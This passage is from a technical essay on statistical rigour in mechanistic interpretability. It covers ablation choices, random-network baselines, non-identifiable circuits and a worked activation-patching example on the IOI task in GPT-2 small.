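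When they enlarged the random circuits, they found that patching the entire model did less damage than patching the circuit alone for IOI and Greater-Than. A fully patched model gives its normal output for the corrupted prompt, but a partly patched model's output can be even further from the clean output. The effect disappeared when they set activations to zero instead. They concluded that the damage caused by removing a circuit can't establish its quality by itself.

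*MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to search for circuits, uses a removal test, a comparison with random circuits of the same size, and a measure of how many components of a published human-made circuit the new circuit recovers, as a share of the total. This third check doesn't depend on the score used to guide the search, but it inherits the published circuit's faults. According to Shi and colleagues' tests, the IOI circuit has both missing and surplus parts.

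### How the rest of the model is switched off

All of these results depend on what replaces the activations outside the circuit. Ablation means overwriting a component to remove its contribution, and Miller and colleagues count six choices a researcher has to make when doing it. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made all six choices the same way.

They then retested Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, whose published score was 87%, and found that each of these changes moved it:

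| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Patch edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Insert activations from one corrupted prompt instead of an average over many | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Calculate the average from more prompts | Higher |
| Average each prompt's percentage instead of dividing the averages | Higher |
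| Test on BABA prompts instead of ABBA | Higher |

The version that patches edges at specific token positions matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis most closely, and its median score was well over 100%. That casts doubt on how general the IOI circuit's equivalence result is. A score above 100% means the circuit outperformed the model on that prompt, so under this ablation it would outperform the model on more than half the prompts, not the 24% that Shi and colleagues recorded. The circuit might still fail the equivalence test, but because it outperforms the model too often rather than too rarely.

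Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. They rightly object that a circuit can match the model on average while being wrong on many individual prompts. The extreme outliers probably come from dividing by logit differences close to zero, so errors in logits would better measure how badly the circuit does.

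A case from another task shows why the choice of ablation can matter so much. A circuit in Pythia-2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. If a researcher replaces every activation in the model with an average over many athletes, accuracy falls to about 33%, the same as guessing. If the replacement comes from one athlete in a different sport, accuracy falls to 0%, because the new activations actively point to a wrong answer. The circuit's own accuracy also fell to 0% under that ablation. Inserting an average removes the answer, while inserting another prompt's activations supplies a rival one, and only a strong circuit can overcome it. (The researchers who found this circuit were looking for where the model recalls the fact, not for a complete circuit, so the result doesn't refute them.)

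The choice of ablation method can even change which circuit is correct. In one of the Tracr models, an edge carries only the positions of the tokens. Those positions are the same for every prompt, so patching in an activation from another prompt preserves them and the edge looks unnecessary. Zeroing the activation destroys them, and the edge becomes essential. Earlier work tested three search algorithms that used patching, but compared their results with the circuit that is correct under zeroing, and none of them recovered it fully. One of the three already patched edges, while the other two worked on whole components. Miller and colleagues adapted those two to work on edges and compared all three with the circuit that is correct under patching, which all three recovered perfectly.

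They conclude that the choice of ablation helps define the task. If you zero the activations outside the IOI circuit, the circuit has to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, but if you replace them with their average over prompts of the same form, it only has to choose the right name. Neither ablation is wrong, but a faithfulness score is nearly meaningless unless you report which one you used.

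Later evidence suggests that the choice of ablation affects how reliably faithfulness identifies the better circuit, as well as the score itself. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran automatic searches with 30 random seeds per task, cut the resulting circuits to equal size, and checked whether the more faithful of two circuits also behaved better on held-out data. In one group of circuits found with EAP-IG, the more faithful circuit was the worse one 24.4% of the time when the ablation used activations from other prompts. When it used average activations, this rose to 46.2%, close to chance. Averages gave the higher score for IOI, but that doesn't necessarily make them the more informative ablation.

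### Analysing a network with nothing to find

Random circuits are parts of a trained network, but a stricter check is to run the whole analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after the best-known check of this kind, the 2009 brain scan of a dead salmon described earlier. Correcting for multiple comparisons solves that case, but some false discoveries remain after the correction.

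In one of the paper's examples, simple classifiers called probes were trained to tell from the activations of BERT, a Google language model, whether a film review was positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer. But when the same probes were trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, no layer of the trained model gave significantly better results than the random copies. Words like "awful" are already in the input, and a random network transforms them without erasing the information they carry.

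The choice of random network determines what the comparison can rule out:

| Comparison network | What it preserves | What a difference from it would show |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input | Training produced the result |
| Random layers, trained word embeddings | What the embeddings already contain | The layers add something |
| One block random | Everything learned elsewhere | The result depends on that block |
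| Partly trained model | Early learning | The result developed later in training |
| Trained model, shuffled labels | All of the model's activations | The activations are related to the label |

For example, the paper used random layers with trained embeddings to study how Pythia-160M represents places. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced that to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. So the trained layers build on the geographic information in the embeddings, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. These checks can take little compute, since 20 random networks are enough for a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048.

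All three of the paper's experiments use probes, not patching. Probes can detect information whether or not the model uses it. Patching changes the output, so the same objection doesn't apply, and we can't infer from the BERT result how often patching produces false circuits.

There is little direct evidence on patching. Makelov and colleagues found a misleading direction in a layer with random weights, but they used an optimised search rather than patching whole heads. Their paper also cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that methods for matching a network to an algorithm can succeed on random networks if the matching is flexible enough. There seems to be no published sweep of ordinary head patches on a randomised transformer.

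A patching sweep on a fully random GPT-2 would need careful reading. The model has no preference for "Mary", so its clean and corrupted runs would have nearly the same logit difference, and normalised scores would be meaningless. The raw effects could still show how strongly one head stands out when no head has learned anything. Randomising only part of the model would be a better way to test a claim about particular heads, provided the model can still do the task.

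### Several circuits that fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts the ways an explanation can go wrong into four kinds:

- **Estimation error.** The result changes with the sample, the random seed or the settings, or the researcher didn't correct for many tests.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. A behaviour spread over half the model has no small circuit to find.
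- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **A mismatch between the measurement and the claim.** A probe finds that information is present, for instance, and the researcher reports that the model uses it.

More data and better statistics reduce estimation error, and random networks reveal many mismatches. None of these helps with non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deepest problem.

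Its smallest example has an input X that is 0 or 1, two components, A and B, that each copy X, and an output that is 1 if either copy is 1. The output is still right if we keep only A and set B to zero. The same is true if we keep only B or keep both, so all three circuits have perfect faithfulness. We still can't pick one by preferring the smallest circuit, because A alone and B alone are the same size and symmetrical.

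Single patches do distinguish these circuits. If we set the input to 0 and patch A to 1, the full model outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Patching B rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. This is a good reason to keep the individual effects from the sweep and check that the final circuit predicts them, since a circuit that matches the model's answers but not its response to patches is missing a working route.

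That example had only four possible circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could test every possible circuit. The main network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested each circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that gave the right answer on all the test data.

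Locating a circuit also didn't determine what it computes. Each neuron can be labelled with a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that is consistent with its activations. The 85 circuits had an average of about 536 consistent sets of labels each, which gave more than 45,000 explanations of one tiny network. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond about four didn't reduce it further.

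These counts exaggerate the problem somewhat. Adding a harmless edge to a working circuit makes another working circuit, so many of the 85 are probably variations on a few. XOR is also easy to match, because a circuit only has to get four combinations of inputs right. Matching a language model's logits on hundreds of varied prompts would eliminate far more candidates. But a language model also has vastly more candidates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can run an exhaustive search on GPT-2, so we don't know how many circuits would pass every test for IOI.

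Méloux and colleagues leave open whether it matters that different circuits can pass the same tests. A researcher who only wants to predict or control the model's behaviour can use any circuit that does so reliably. But a claim that GPT-2 chooses "Mary" by one particular route needs evidence against the other routes, and faithfulness alone can't provide it. If two circuits pass the same tests, the researcher should report both and look for a patch where they predict different results.

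## A worked example from sweep to verdict

Suppose a researcher runs a noising sweep of a 144-head model on the IOI task, using 24 prompt pairs, each from a different template. The corruption swaps the repeated name, and the measure is the logit for the right name minus the logit for the wrong one. The five heads below and their numbers are invented, though several of the heads resemble real ones in GPT-2 small.

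| Head | Mean effect | Standard deviation | Positive pairs | Standard error | Mean / standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.45 | 24 | 0.092 | 9.8 |
| B | 0.40 | 1.40 | 14 | 0.286 | 1.4 |
| C | −0.60 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.082 | −7.3 |
| D | 0.12 | 0.10 | 22 | 0.020 | 5.9 |
| E | 0.03 | 0.15 | 13 | 0.031 | 1.0 |

The standard error is the standard deviation divided by √24. With 144 heads and 24 pairs, the Bonferroni cut-off is about 4.2 standard errors in either direction, so A, C and D pass while B and E fail. The sign test gives the same results. Its p-values for C (0.000003) and D (0.00004) are below the corrected limit of 0.00035, while those for B (0.54) and E (0.84) are far above it.

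Ranking the heads by absolute mean effect would give A, C, B, D, E. This puts E last and B above D, although D's effect is far more consistent. Ranking by signed effect is worse, because the top three would be A, B and D, of which only A will turn out to belong to the circuit. Even ranking by the last column would include D and miss E.

### New templates and control patches

The researcher now measures the five heads on 12 held-out templates, with one prompt pair each. The three heads that passed the sweep also get a control patch on the original prompts. For the clean prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the control donor could be "John and Mary went to the park. John gave a basket of fruit to", which has the same answer.

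| Head | Sweep | New templates | Control patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.02 | Not run |
| C | −0.60 | −0.55 | −0.04 |
| D | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| E | 0.03 | 0.02 | Not run |

**Head A supports the behaviour.** Its effect barely shrinks on new templates, and the control patch has only 6% of the real patch's effect. This control doesn't show what information A carries, because the donor has the same names in the same order as the clean prompt.

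A different control can separate those two properties. Wang and colleagues tested the heads in GPT-2 small that signal where the repeated name first appeared. Patching these heads from donor sentences that changed that position lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the later heads that use the signal. Donors with different names in the same positions caused less than 8% of that fall. The heads therefore pass on the repeated name's position, not the name itself.

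**Head B's average came from a few prompts.** Suppose two of its 24 effects are 4.6 and the other 22 average 0.02. The researcher should read those two prompts first, since the cause may be trivial, such as a name that takes two tokens and misaligns the clean and corrupted prompts.

Despite the result on new templates, B might still matter on some rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in 12 produces a large effect, a set of 12 new prompts will include no such prompt about 35% of the time. Writing more prompts like the two unusual ones would test this possibility directly, whereas confirming an average effect of 0.40 with this much variation would take more than 160 ordinary pairs.

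**Head C is a negative component.** It belongs in the circuit as much as head A does, because it works against the right answer on 23 of the 24 pairs and on the new templates, while the control patch has almost no effect.

**Head D is repeatable but not specific.** The control patch produces 92% of the real patch's effect, so D responds to almost any change of prompt. If the 0.01 difference between the two effects has a standard error of 0.02, any answer-dependent part of D's effect is probably at most 0.05 logits.

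The five heads from Huang's word-copying experiment in GPT-2 small, described earlier, are a real example of this. Four of them are in the first two layers, where a change can disturb all the later layers. The same experiment on DistilGPT2, a smaller model, did show a task-specific effect (p = 0.001), so a verdict like D's applies only to the model tested.

Huang also ranks causal claims by strength, including, from weakest to strongest, an intervention effect, a specific causal contribution and a mechanistic role. D has an intervention effect, while A and C make specific contributions. Showing that A and C have a mechanistic role would require evidence of how they work, such as where they attend and what they write.

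Control results are often less clear than these. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* patched one group of heads from prompts that followed the same rule as the receiving prompt but used different tokens. In Llama 3.1-8B, this raised accuracy to 83%, the same as with matching tokens. In Gemma 2-2B, it had only 69% of the effect of patching with matching tokens, which suggests that those heads carry both the rule and some information about the particular tokens. Similarly, if A's control effect had been 0.30 instead of 0.05, it would have been sensible to conclude that about two-thirds of A's effect depends on the answer.

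### Finding the backup

Nothing so far gives any reason to keep E. But suppose that when the researcher noises A, E's direct contribution to the right answer rises more than that of any other later head. The researcher then noises the two together:

| Heads noised | Effect |
|---|---|
| A | 0.90 |
| E | 0.03 |
| A and E | 1.35 |

Noising E lowers the result by a further 0.45 logits when A is already noised, about 15 times its effect alone. The interaction is 1.35 − 0.90 − 0.03 = 0.42. E is therefore a backup for A, and A matters more than it appeared to in the sweep. When E is already noised, noising A lowers the result by 1.32 logits instead of 0.90, so E normally makes up for about a third of the loss.

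The researcher still has to rule out that any extra disturbance would have the same effect. Suppose they noise A together with each of 20 random heads in turn, all of which have little effect alone, and none adds more than 0.12. E adds more than any of them, which gives a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048. That would be adequate if E had been the only candidate.

*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) met the same limit in a model that processes images and text. It compared each group of heads with 20 random groups, too few for any result to pass Holm's correction for 12 tests. Holm's correction is slightly more lenient than Bonferroni's, but it still requires the smallest p-value to be below about 0.004, which would have taken at least 239 random groups.

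Fewer controls are available for testing single heads. With A and E excluded, the model has only 142 other heads, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/143, or 0.007. That is low enough for a Bonferroni correction covering up to seven suspected backups. The researcher should also repeat the joint patch on the new templates, because the search that found E used the original prompts.

The word "backup" describes when E matters but doesn't explain how it works. Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers in GPT-2 small and called the eight heads that then had the largest direct effect backups. Four of these closely resemble name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy them, one mostly copies the first mention of the giver's name, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses.

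Wang and colleagues also needed joint interventions to justify including weak heads in their circuit. Removing each of the 26 heads changed the circuit's logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's, once the researchers had removed a suitable set of other heads. They chose that set separately for each head, which makes the test lenient.

### If the 24 pairs came from four templates

Now suppose the original 24 pairs came from four templates, with six pairs each, and that effects from the same template have a correlation of 0.5. The standard errors are then 1.87 times as large:

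| Head | Ratio with 24 templates | Ratio with 4 templates |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9.8 | 5.2 |
| B | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| C | −7.3 | −3.9 |
| D | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| E | 1.0 | 0.5 |

C and D would no longer pass with a cut-off of 4.2. That cut-off is still too low, because it is only valid for 24 independent pairs. The Bonferroni cut-off for a t-test on four template averages is about 18, so A would fail as well, and the sweep could only suggest candidates.

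The verdicts would then depend on the 12 new templates, where the researcher tests five heads instead of 144 and the Bonferroni cut-off is only 3.1. If the standard deviations stay the same, the ratios are 6.5 for A, −4.8 for C and 3.8 for D, so all three effects are still repeatable. But the control patches and the joint patch of A and E used the original prompts. The conclusions that A and C are specific, that D is not, and that E is a backup remain uncertain until the researcher repeats those patches on the new templates.

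B's verdict would change too. If both of its large effects came from one template, they would be two of only six pairs, and B might belong to a circuit the model uses only for that wording. This is a realistic possibility. When Wu and colleagues traced a circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups.

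The choice of donors can also change which effects pass. Mazaheri ran the same object-tracking sweep four times, randomly reassigning which prompt supplied activations to which each time. After correction for multiple tests, 21, 19, 15 and 23 of the 42 components were significant, but only 14 passed all four times. Ten of the 12 that passed only sometimes were individual heads with tiny effects. In this example, the corrupted prompt follows directly from the clean one, so that pairing can't be reassigned, but the control donors could have been different prompts. Results as clear as those for A and C should still pass with other control donors, and repeating the test with a few new draws would check this.

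### The order of checks

The cheapest checks that can rule out the most come first:

1. Confirm that the code patches the intended activation and nothing else.
2. Choose the measure, the smallest effect worth explaining and the correction for multiple tests, and set some templates aside.
3. Run the sweep, plot every effect, and calculate each head's interval and number of positive pairs.
4. Read the prompts behind any extreme effects.
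5. Measure the shortlisted heads on the new templates.
6. Run control patches on the heads whose effects hold up.
7. Noise each confirmed head together with its suspected backups.
8. Test the whole circuit on held-out prompts by patching everything outside it.

A coding error can ruin all the later steps without making the results look strange. In GPT-2, an attention layer puts its heads' outputs side by side and then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. Huang found existing code meant to zero one head that instead zeroed a slice of the layer's final output, where each slice contains a mixture of all 12 heads. The measured effects had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.057), and the two top-five lists shared no heads.

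To guard against this mistake, Huang's code checks that the intervention changes only the requested head's values before the mixing step, and that removing the intervention restores the original output exactly. Patching a run with its own activations wouldn't reveal the mistake, because overwriting the wrong slice with identical numbers also changes nothing.

The search for backups comes late because it needs a confirmed main head to start from. Until then, the researcher shouldn't rule out heads like E.

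The patches after the sweep in this example need far fewer runs than the sweep itself. The sweep takes 3,504 runs, while the new templates, control patches and joint patch of A and E take 204 in total. The 20 random comparisons for E add 480. Huang's full analysis of GPT-2 small took 199 seconds on an Apple M5 processor without a graphics card. Huang drew the 1,000 random sets of heads from effects already measured, so they needed no extra runs.

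A finished circuit should also predict how the model behaves on new kinds of prompt. Wang and colleagues' circuit relies on detecting which name is repeated, so they added a sentence that repeated the other name too. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the added sentence repeated the giver's name instead, this happened 0.4% of the time, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors. They acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

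### What to report

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend keeping the results in one large table, with a row for each patching experiment and a column for each measure. Readers can then easily redo the analysis with a different measure or cut-off. If an automated search selected the circuit, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report how much its edges and error vary across bootstrap samples, and to say so if the mechanism appears only under particular settings.

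For a sweep like the one above, a report should include:

- **The effect on every prompt pair.** B's mean and standard deviation alone don't reveal that two pairs produced nearly all of its average.
- **An interval for each effect.** After the Bonferroni correction, A's runs from 0.51 to 1.29 and D's from 0.03 to 0.21. If the smallest effect worth explaining is 0.1 logits, D's interval isn't wholly above it.
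- **The number of components tested.** A reader who sees only these five heads might apply a cut-off of 2.8 standard errors, which is right for five tests but much too low for 144.
- **The corruption used**, the direction of patching, and how the researcher chose the donors.
- **The control patches**, including the number of random comparisons, since that number limits how small a p-value can be.
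- **The held-out results for every shortlisted head**, including failures such as B, and whether the held-out prompts use new templates or only new names.
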